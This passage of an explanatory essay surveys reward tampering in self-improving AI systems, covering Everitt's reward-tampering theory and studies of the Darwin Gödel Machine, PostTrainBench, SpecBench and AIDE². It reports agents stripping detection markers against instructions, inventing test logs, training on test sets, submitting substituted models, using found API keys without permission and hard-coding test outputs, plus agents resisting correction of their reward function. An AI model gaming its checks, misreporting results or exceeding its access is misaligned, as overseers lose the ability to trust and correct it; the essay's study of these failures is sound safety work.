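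Everitt and colleagues also describe an "ignorant" agent, which judges the future by its current utility function but wrongly predicts that modifying itself won't change its behaviour. It is therefore indifferent to changing its utility function and may damage itself by accident.

To apply this to an outer loop, write φ for the scoring procedure before the edit and φ′ for the procedure after it. The possible rewards are

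r = S_φ′(θ′, τ)  or  r = S_φ(θ′, τ)

If a system's reward comes from its evaluator as it stands after the edit, an edit that makes that evaluator return 100% gets the highest possible reward. This resembles hedonistic valuation. SEAL instead scores the edited system with an evaluator fixed before the edit. A harness that runs its own tests and reports its own results is closer to using the edited evaluator, even if its designers think of their scoring code as fixed.

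An outer loop is only partly like a rational agent. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification will do and can make any modification at any time. An outer loop has no foresight, and it can reward a change to the judge only after an edit has made one. It resembles the agent more closely if the model that proposes the edits can predict which ones will raise the score.

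Using the current standard also has drawbacks. The original utility function may be wrong, and a realistic agent would resist the designers' attempts to correct it. The agent may also stop itself from exploring or learning better values if doing so would lower its expected utility. The theorem also assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about its environment depend on which self-modifications it has made. Tying the agent to its current standard doesn't prevent the chess agent from altering the chess program to report false wins, which would leave the utility function unchanged but give it false input.

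### Where the causal paths lead

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) covers both changes to the judge and changes to its input. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which nodes represent the agent's decisions, its rewards and other relevant facts, and arrows represent possible causal influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Even if such a path exists, the agent may have no such reason, because the influence may be useless.

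For a self-edit, two of the relevant paths are

edit → new version → answers → score

edit → scoring procedure → score

Designers want an edit to raise the score only by improving the system, not by changing the evaluator. Keeping the evaluator unchanged from before the edit prevents the latter. Everitt and colleagues call the equivalent design for an agent current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function, and trace it to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine.

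In one example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. The initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds, but the user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it observes sets both rewards to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

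Having the agent judge outcomes by its current reward function removes this behaviour but may still produce the wrong result. If the agent plans for the effects of later changes to its reward function, it will avoid the user, preserve the mistaken function and gather rocks. If it instead plans as if its current function will always guide its actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

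For self-edits, this suggests keeping the evaluator unchanged during each comparison but letting people replace it between comparisons. The system should get no reward for preventing a replacement. If nobody could ever change the evaluator, its mistakes would persist, as with the agent that keeps gathering rocks.

These results also rest on assumptions about the reward function. It must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward at each step must depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in place. For the agent that plans around reward changes, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Everitt and colleagues show how these assumptions can fail with examples in which an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate, or to learn something from the user's reaction.

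A fixed evaluator can still receive false inputs. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. The reward function hasn't changed, but its information about the car's position is wrong. Similarly, a self-edit could make the harness write a false log, which the unchanged scoring function then reads. Keeping the scoring function fixed therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking if the edit can alter the logs, files or timers that the function relies on, as o3 did with the timing functions.

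Everitt and colleagues propose basing the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, or on the agent's beliefs about the state of the world. A reward function with access to the history could detect that the car never moved. Belief-based rewards work only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly and observations sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task. Both proposals are hard to implement, and neither helps if the evaluator measures the wrong thing.

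Isolating the evaluator so that no edit can reach it is sensible for present systems, and may seem simpler than applying this theory. But Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. They prefer designs that leave the agent no reason to try. However, their analysis concerns idealised agents, and they acknowledge that the designs still need to be turned into practical algorithms and tested.

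### Incentives that an outer loop brings out

Even with a fixed evaluator and a plain baseline, an edit can affect what happens in later rounds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that training each learner only on its immediate reward can fail to prevent this problem when an outer loop is added, even though the reward stays the same.

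Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like, or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner wouldn't learn it more often than chance, however much capacity and experience it had. Changing the training method can cause the learner to learn behaviour for which the incentive was previously hidden.

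Their outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Because it copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings, it can select directly for behaviour.

In one experiment, an agent repeatedly played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward was as follows.

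| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns an agent 0.5 more in the current round but lowers its reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents to care only about the current reward, so the agents should have defected. Without an outer loop, they almost always did. With population-based training as the outer loop, they often learned to cooperate. They did so more often when populations were larger and the intervals between rounds of selection were shorter.

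The other test was a prediction problem. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so predicting zero for both gave the lowest expected error at any one step. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. Such a prediction raised the current error but lowered the later one. Ordinary training also passed this test, while population-based training with large populations often failed it.

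Part of the result arises because, when the outer loop compares agents after several rounds, those that have been cooperating benefit from their own earlier moves. But the agents sometimes cooperated even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that population-based training also relies on a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round and therefore receives a higher reward now.

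They tested the two explanations separately. A different outer loop, which optimised total reward over an interval, produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without any outer loop. An outer loop is therefore just one way to bring out a hidden incentive, and setting a learner to value only immediate reward doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

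As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that makes a sacrifice then benefits whichever learner arrives next and gains no advantage over its competitors. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level seen without an outer loop. However, with ten learners and selection after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

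The results were more mixed in a simulated news recommender. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training but also changed users' interests and the mix of users more. It caused less of this shift than ordinary training at accuracies below 60%, and more above that level. Context swapping was not effective here. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users, so its results are not evidence of how much real recommenders do so.

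Some self-editing systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, search for improvements by building on their best versions. An edit that slightly lowers the current score could survive if its descendants score well enough. Designers often want this, since an edit that improves the system's editing tools may raise scores only later. But the same selection could favour an edit that leaves test answers in a file that later versions can read, or one that leads later versions to propose edits tailored to the grader. The search cannot distinguish these edits from useful ones by score alone.

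Krueger and colleagues used simple learners in environments built to contain the incentive, and the agent in the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable parameter. Their experiments show that selection can produce this effect, but not how often it would in a language model that edits itself. A real edit's delayed benefit may be too small or too rare to affect selection amid the noise. So far, researchers have seen only the loss of variety in Cheong and colleagues' templates, which didn't require giving up any present reward.

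## Has this happened in systems that improve themselves?

At least one self-improving system has reached a perfect score by disabling the check that the score depended on. This happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own harness. The disabled check did not contribute to the system's main result, a rise from 20% to 50% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, which seems to have been mostly real. Research on similar systems has also found misleading scores even when no agent cheated, and agents that cheated when training other models.

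### How the Darwin Gödel Machine selects edits

Zhang and colleagues began with one simple coding agent. It had a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files, which could only replace a whole file at a time. The language model behind it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout the SWE-bench run. Each of the 80 iterations produced one new version of the agent:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
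2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software developer.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which creates a new version.
4. The new version attempts benchmark tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

About half of the new versions in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. A low score doesn't keep a version out of the archive, but it does make the version less likely to become a parent. If a version solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

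w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

A version that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless version that solves 20%. The search therefore moves on from a strong version after trying many edits to it, and weak versions can always still be selected.

Testing every version on all of SWE-bench would be too expensive, so the tests come in stages. Each version first attempts 10 tasks. Versions that can edit code then attempt 50 more. If a version solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140. Even so, a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

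### How much of the gain was real

For a version that solves half of 200 tasks, the chance error is about 3.5 percentage points, so luck can't explain a gain of 30 points. The edits also make sense as engineering. The agent can now view selected lines of a file and replace an exact piece of text. It also makes several attempts at each task and uses another model to choose the best one, so part of the gain probably comes from extra computation.

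The second benchmark, Polyglot, contains programming tasks in several languages and allows a rough estimate of how much selection inflated the score. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 points. When Zhang and colleagues ran the first and best versions on the full benchmark, the scores were 14.2% and 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points. Picking the best of many versions on only 50 tasks would produce a gap like this without any cheating. The edits may also have suited those 50 tasks in particular, since o1 proposed them after reading about failures on the same tasks.

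More worryingly, the edits could have contained answers. In the SWE-bench run, o1 saw the hidden tests for the failed task but the agent attempting it did not, so an edit could in principle have passed on information from the tests. Zhang and colleagues instructed o1 to avoid changes specific to any one software project, and they found no sign of memorised solutions when they inspected the logs and edits by hand.

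The transfer tests are stronger evidence, because stored answers to one benchmark wouldn't help on another. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The best agent from the Polyglot run showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model inside the agents. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the benchmark that guided each search.

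| Benchmark | New model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The paper concludes that the improvements carry over to other models. This is convincing for SWE-bench but not for Polyglot, where the gains with other models were just over one point and could be chance. The Polyglot search tested its agents with o3-mini, so its edits may mostly have compensated for that model's weaknesses. This isn't cheating, but designers who wanted a better harness for any model would have got much less than the 16.5-point gain on the full benchmark suggests.

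### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues noticed that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long text to work from, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had never run them. Sakana AI, which developed the system with a laboratory at the University of British Columbia, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log became part of the text the agent worked from, so the agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

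Sakana AI describes the invented logs as reward hacking. That seems too strong, because SWE-bench's own tests determined the score, so an invented test result couldn't raise it. The same behaviour would be rewarded in a system that based the score on the agent's own report of its test results.

To see whether the system could fix the problem, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate 150-iteration experiment with a different score. Each version attempted only three SWE-bench tasks. Whenever the agent really used a tool, its harness added special markers to the record. A model that imitated this record would tend to copy the markers too, so the scoring code searched the model's own text for them and treated any it found as a sign of invented tool use. On each task, a version could earn up to one point for avoiding invented tool use and, if it succeeded, a second point for using tools in every call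 to the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

One version reached 1.67, and Zhang and colleagues judge that it did so honestly. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented tool call from the model's text if no tool had run. This remedy may be closer to reward hacking than their judgment implies. It helps the agent by keeping false results out of its working text, but it also removes the text that the detector searches. The model may have kept inventing tool use as often as before.

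Another version scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits. In the second edit, the agent removed the markers from its harness and recorded tool use in a different format, although it had been instructed not to change the markers. The detector relied on those markers, so it could no longer catch the model making up tool use.

The agent had changed the information that the scoring code relied on. It hadn't altered the code itself, which Zhang and colleagues had hidden from it. Hiding the code apparently helped, since they report that this kind of hacking was more common when the agent could see the checking functions. They give no rates, but the remark suggests that the agent sometimes used what it knew about the scoring.

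The edit doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the detector. The comments in the edit describe a move from text markers to a structured format, which is an ordinary change for a programmer to make. A model asked to improve its logging might have removed the markers during a general tidy-up, although it would still have been ignoring an explicit instruction.

Sakana AI says the researchers caught the change quickly because the archive keeps a traceable record of every edit. Judged by score alone, this version would have been the best of the run. Sakana AI writes that markers disappeared "in some cases", which implies more than one, but the paper's appendix describes only this one in detail. The case shows that a self-improving system can tamper with its evaluation, but it gives little indication of how often this happens.

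### High scorers with disappointing descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's score to estimate both how well the agent solves programming tasks now and how good its descendants are likely to be. A score that accurately measures current ability can still be a poor predictor of the descendants' quality. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well the score predicts that quality.

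They used the biological term "clade" for an agent and all its descendants. After each search had finished, they took the best score among an agent's descendants, leaving out the agent itself, as the measure of its potential. They then compared this with the estimates that guided three systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, another coding agent that edits its own code, both rely on the agent's own benchmark score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, their own system, instead uses the share of all test attempts in the clade that succeeded:

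estimated potential = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

Suppose version A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its three children solve 21 each, while version B solves 24 and its three children solve 30 each. A's own score is higher, at 50% to B's 40%. The clade estimates, which combine each version's results with its children's, are 93/240 (39%) for A and 114/240 (48%) for B, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to build on B.

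The table shows the correlation between each system's estimate and the best score among the descendants, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. In the weighted figures, estimates based on more test attempts count more.

| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
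| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

If an agent scores two standard deviations above average, we should expect its best descendant to be only about 0.9 standard deviations above average with a correlation of 0.444, and about 0.5 with a correlation of 0.274. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law again, with future potential as the goal, and it can lead the search to put most of its effort into the wrong agents even if none of them cheats.

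These correlations need some caution because chance error and the number of descendants both affect them. A score of 45% on 60 tasks has a chance error of about 6 percentage points, which would weaken the correlation even if true ability predicted potential perfectly. Systems that favour high scorers also give them more descendants, which would strengthen the correlation, because the best of 20 versions will usually score higher than the best of two. When calculating their own system's figures, Wang, Piękos and colleagues left out the evaluations most closely tied to the outcome, to avoid building the outcome into the estimate. Even so, the system's unweighted lead on SWE-bench is small (0.512 against 0.444), and its figures change a lot with the weighting.

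An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion more directly. They ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always built on the highest-scoring agent. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the normal version. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent also included two versions that scored lower than their parents, and a search that rejected every drop in score would have discarded both.

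The clade estimate's effect on the final agents is less clear. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3% and SICA's 50.0%. All three systems started from an agent that solved 40%. Each gap is only two tasks, and SICA ran into repeated errors partway through. The difference in computation was much larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, though part of this difference came from running edits and tests in parallel.

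In a larger run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the set from which the 60 came, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang, Piękos and colleagues then tested the first and best agents on tasks from a related benchmark, excluding any that the search had used. The first agent scored 34.8% and the best scored 40.1%, so the agent had improved on unseen tasks too. A system with better guidance about which versions to build on can therefore also make real gains.

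### Agents that train other models

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine change code but not model weights. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose task is to change a model's weights. They gave each coding agent a small language model, a benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip, and told the agent to train the model to score as highly as possible on the benchmark.

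The agent trains a different model and leaves its own weights and code unchanged, so this isn't self-editing. The incentive is similar, however, because the agent chooses the training data and settings, and the reported result is the trained model's score. Rank and colleagues used four small models and seven benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice. Their rules prohibited training on the test questions, changing the evaluation code and submitting a model other than the one provided.

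Some agents trained on the test set anyway. Others downloaded a version of the model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, and submitted it in place of their own work. These versions averaged 51.1%, while the best agent averaged 23.2%, so an undetected swap could more than double an agent's result.

Agents also found API keys (credentials for online services) and used them without permission to generate training data. Rank and colleagues count this as reward hacking too. It is misconduct, but it differs from the other two cases because the extra data could have made the trained model better.

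A language model judge checked for contaminated data and substituted models. If it detected cheating, the run received the untrained model's score, but an agent kept the full benefit of any cheating the judge missed. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking in machine learning tasks, notes that several of the rules given to the agents are oddly specific and may be patches added after preliminary experiments.

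Other agents took care to avoid contamination. When Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model for HumanEval, a set of Python problems, it wrote a filter with over 70 function names to keep the benchmark's problems out of the training data. The trained model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%.

Even when an agent doesn't cheat, a gain on PostTrainBench can be hard to interpret. Untrained models often fail to answer in the required format, so an agent could raise the score considerably just by teaching the format. On a set of science questions where guessing would score 25%, one untrained model scored 8.5%. The untrained models averaged 7.5% when given only the question, but 18.1% when the prompt also included a few worked examples. Only five of the agent set-ups that Rank and colleagues compared averaged more than that.

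The highest scores came from narrow training. One agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of function calling, in which a model must write correct requests to software tools. Google's finished version scored 67%, but Google had trained it for many purposes, while the agent had trained its version for only one.

### Losing safety behaviour that no test measures

A task score can miss changes in safety behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves through experience. They called changes with unintended and sometimes harmful results "misevolution". They found that agents could become less likely to behave safely and refuse harmful requests as they accumulated memories. Some agents also introduced security vulnerabilities when they created and reused tools. These problems appeared even in agents built on leading models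 such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A memory can act as a self-edit, because it changes how the agent behaves on later tasks. Suppose an agent keeps notes on what worked, and one note records that tasks finish sooner if it doesn't stop to ask for permission. If the agent follows that note, its task score may rise, and unless a test checks whether it asked, the score won't reflect that it stopped asking.

A model that trains on its own successful outputs could lose its habit of refusing dangerous requests, much as SEAL lost knowledge of earlier passages. An outer loop that relied on the task score would still accept the edit.

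Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improvement in their own system could amplify misalignment over successive generations if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety and robustness. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents from their experiments, which ran in isolated environments with strict time limits.

### What later versions inherit

A kept edit becomes part of the system that makes the next one. Zhang and colleagues' comparisons show how much this can help or harm later edits. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so no improvement could help with later editing. In another, the system had no archive and always edited the latest working version. The table gives the best scores as percentages.

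| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always edits the latest version | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The second row suggests that good edits to the agent also helped it make better edits later. The third suggests that bad edits do lasting damage when the search can't return to an earlier version. Without the archive, the score rose by only 3 points on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot. Only 32.5% of new versions could still edit code, compared with 51.3% with the archive. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single poor modification made all later improvements harder.

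An archive offers less protection against an edit that raises the score falsely. If an edit lifted a version's recorded score from 20% to 95% without improving it, and its number of children stayed the same, its weight in the selection formula would rise from about 0.05 to 0.99, making it around 21 times as likely to become a parent, relative to the other versions. The normal Darwin Gödel Machine bars versions with a perfect score from becoming parents, presumably because there is nothing left to improve. This rule would happen to stop a version that falsely recorded exactly 100% from having descendants, even though it would top the ranking. It isn't a reliable safeguard, because a version that falsely recorded 95% could still have many.

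Estimating an agent's potential from its whole clade doesn't solve this either. It reduces the effect of luck, because an agent's children don't inherit its lucky score. But if the agent's code falsifies results, children that inherit the code will have false scores too, and the clade estimate will appear to give even stronger evidence that the lineage is good. Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe the Success-Story Algorithm, a method from the 1990s that regularly undoes self-modifications that weren't followed by a higher long-term rate of reward. It could remove an edit whose benefit was temporary, but it would keep one that permanently raised the recorded reward.

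*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure it uses to propose and apply later edits. The part that proposes changes can read the entire archive of earlier agents and their evaluations, so an agent could learn which edits really helped, but also which kinds of edit the scoring tends to reward by mistake. A fault in the editing procedure could also affect every later version, even if the code for solving tasks was sound.

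Agents can also inherit the effects of a faulty test from earlier versions. Research from September 2026 indicates that a corrupted benchmark can leave lasting faults in the agents that evolve on it.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an edit passes only from parent to child, so researchers who find a bad one can remove it by discarding that version and its descendants. Removal is harder if separate lineages exchange improvements, as they do in Group-Evolving Agents, a system described in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026). Versions from different branches of the search take part in the same improvement step, so both useful tools and hacks can spread quickly. Once a hack has spread to other branches, deleting the version that first made the edit and its direct descendants no longer removes the hack. A study from October 2026 examines hacks that spread between agents.

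## Can held-out tests expose a false improvement?

A held-out test can expose many false improvements, because an edit that only fits the tasks used for the reward should gain little on tasks the system has never seen. But detecting a small gain takes far more tasks than most benchmarks contain, and a private test gradually becomes less useful if its scores are used to choose which edits to keep.

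The basic method is to measure the gain from an edit twice, on tasks the system could see and on tasks it couldn't. Write V for the score on the visible tasks and H for the score on the hidden ones. The part of the gain that failed to carry over is

[V(θ′) − V(θ)] − [H(θ′) − H(θ)]

Suppose the old version scores 60% on the visible tasks and 45% on the hidden ones, and the new version scores 75% and 47%. The edit raised the visible score by 15 points and the hidden score by 2, so 13 points of the gain did not carry over to the hidden tasks. The hidden tasks are harder for both versions, so comparing the gains largely cancels out the difference in difficulty.

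### Programs that pass only the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to programs that coding agents write from scratch. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, the agent gets a written specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a hidden test might require all three in one query. Every task has a reference program that passes all the tests, so full marks are possible.

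The measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

This compares scores instead of gains, but the two should be nearly the same here because the agent starts from an outline with almost no working code.

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two under each of three search strategies. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length is only a rough guide to the size of the gap (R² = 0.21).

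The clearest case of cheating came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the outputs instead of compiling anything. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search chose between programs by their visible scores, so it discarded the real compiler and kept the lookup table.

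Neither longer searches nor better visible tests reliably closed the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

### Cheating or failure to generalise?

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap. They argue that a positive gap shows that the agent gamed the visible tests, because the hidden tests add no new requirements. Their inspection of the programs suggests that the gap also includes other failures. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones for this reason, and they accept that this was not deliberate reward hacking. The larger gaps for weaker models, mentioned earlier, are also what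 one would expect if many of the failures occurred because the tasks were difficult.

A gap in pass rates can appear without any gaming. Suppose each feature of a program works correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. Tests of single features will then pass 90% of the time, and tests that need three features will pass 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. The gap is 17 points, although the program is equally good in both cases. A gap of zero doesn't show that a program is sound either, since a program that fails every test also has a gap of zero.

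The same question applies to an earlier study by the same researchers, included as an appendix. It used 43 tasks from KernelBench, where agents speed up kernels (small programs that each run one operation on a graphics processor), and 10 from ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems from programming contests. The agents worked for 100 steps and saw only a proxy score. For kernels, the proxy was speed in isolation, and the real task was to speed up the training of a whole model with the kernel in it. For the contest problems, the proxy was the score on a limited set of test cases, and the real task was to score well on the full set.

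In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones, the proxy improved but the real task did not. The problem grew with the length of the search. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a proxy gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

These rates are high, but the criterion is strict. An optimisation counts as reward hacking if the proxy rises at all and the real score doesn't. Suppose an agent's changes have no real effect, and the final measurement of the real score is equally likely to fall slightly above or below the starting point. After 100 steps, the agent will almost certainly have found a version with a higher proxy score by luck, so about half of these harmless optimisations would count as reward hacking. The criterion can also miss real gains. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, making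 it 1.5 times as fast shortens training by about 0.7%, which ordinary variation in timing could hide.

The ALE-Bench figure could therefore mostly reflect ordinary overfitting to a small set of test cases. The KernelBench figure is harder to explain by chance alone. It includes kernels that failed outright when used in training, and the study mentions exploits such as disabling gradients (the signals a network learns from) and specialising a kernel to a few input sizes. However, the figure does not measure the share of agents that cheated.

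The researchers also tried having the model review its own search for signs of reward hacking. On KernelBench, a review with a 15% chance of happening after each step lowered the rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, but chances of 10% and 20% did not lower it. Reviewing every significant gain lowered the KernelBench rate to 59.1% but raised the ALE-Bench rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. There is no obvious reason for 15% to work when 10% and 20% don't, so at least some of this pattern is probably noise.

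If the system scores higher on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, the gap is best treated as evidence that the visible score is too high. The designers can reject the edit for that reason, whether or not the system cheated.

### Choosing edits by their private scores

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built private scores into the outer loop itself. Their system, AIDE², comes from Weco AI, the company that also produced SpecBench. It improves a research agent, which takes a piece of code with a measurable score, such as the accuracy of a trained model, and repeatedly rewrites the code to raise that score. Each round works as follows:

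1. A second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the harness of the best version so far.
2. The new version works on a fixed set of tasks and has a fixed amount of money to spend on each. It sees only a public score.
3. It submits one solution per task, and the system scores the solutions on private data. The average is the version's grade.
4. The system keeps the rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far.

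A version never receives the private scores, so it can't tune its solutions to the private data. It also can't win by using a larger budget than its predecessors.

In an eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best version on the public score, so an outer loop that relied on public scores might have accepted them. A few of these may have been good edits whose private grades were low by chance.

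The final grade is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of almost 100. The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by about 0.011 each on average, and Srikanth and colleagues consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small relative to variation between runs. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the grades whether the gains extend beyond the tasks used for selection, so they ran the starting agent, the versions from steps 47 and 85, and the production agent on four outside benchmarks. Higher is better in each column, and the ranges are one standard error.

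| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

MLE-Bench and FML-Bench test machine learning work. WeatherBench 2 supplies a single task, improving a weather-forecasting program, which resembles nothing in the selection tasks.

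This is good evidence that the edits made the starting agent better. The comparison with the production agent is less clear. Among the benchmarks with more than one task, only ALE-Bench shows a lead well outside the margin of error. The starting agent was also easy to improve on, because it was a pared-down version of an older agent and copied its whole history into most of its prompts. The prompts kept growing until some runs exceeded the model's limit and stopped. Later versions used short summaries, which left more of the budget for trying solutions.

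In this run, the production agent proposed the edits, rather than the edited agent itself. In a follow-up, Srikanth and colleagues let the step 47 version propose them instead. Over three runs of 50 steps, the average final grade was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the production agent proposed the edits. They consider three runs too few to say which is better.

### Less reward hacking, and a repaired scorer

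Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on kernels, which weren't among the selection tasks. They used 38 pairs, each with a kernel and a model to train with it. A kernel counted as a hack if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but then crashed in training or kept less than half of that speedup there. The earlier KernelBench study used a different criterion, so the rates aren't comparable.

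The rate fell from 55% (21 pairs) for the starting agent to 39% (15 pairs) at step 47 and 32% (12 pairs) at step 85. The production agent's rate was 39% (15 pairs). The fall from 21 pairs to 12 is unlikely to be chance, though the evidence is weaker than those counts suggest because the pairs aren't all independent. The step 85 version beat the production agent by only three pairs, which could easily be chance.

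Nobody knows which edits caused the fall. One candidate is an instruction that the step 85 version adds whenever it asks the model for code, which reminds the model that a private test it can't see will score the solution and tells it to prefer robust approaches. If this instruction is the cause, the agent may hack less only because it expects a hidden test. Comparing runs with and without the instruction would help settle this, and so would a replication by someone other than Weco AI, which was testing its own product.

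Another edit added a small patch for a faulty scorer. The private scoring script for one task crashed on all of its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the patch prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it.

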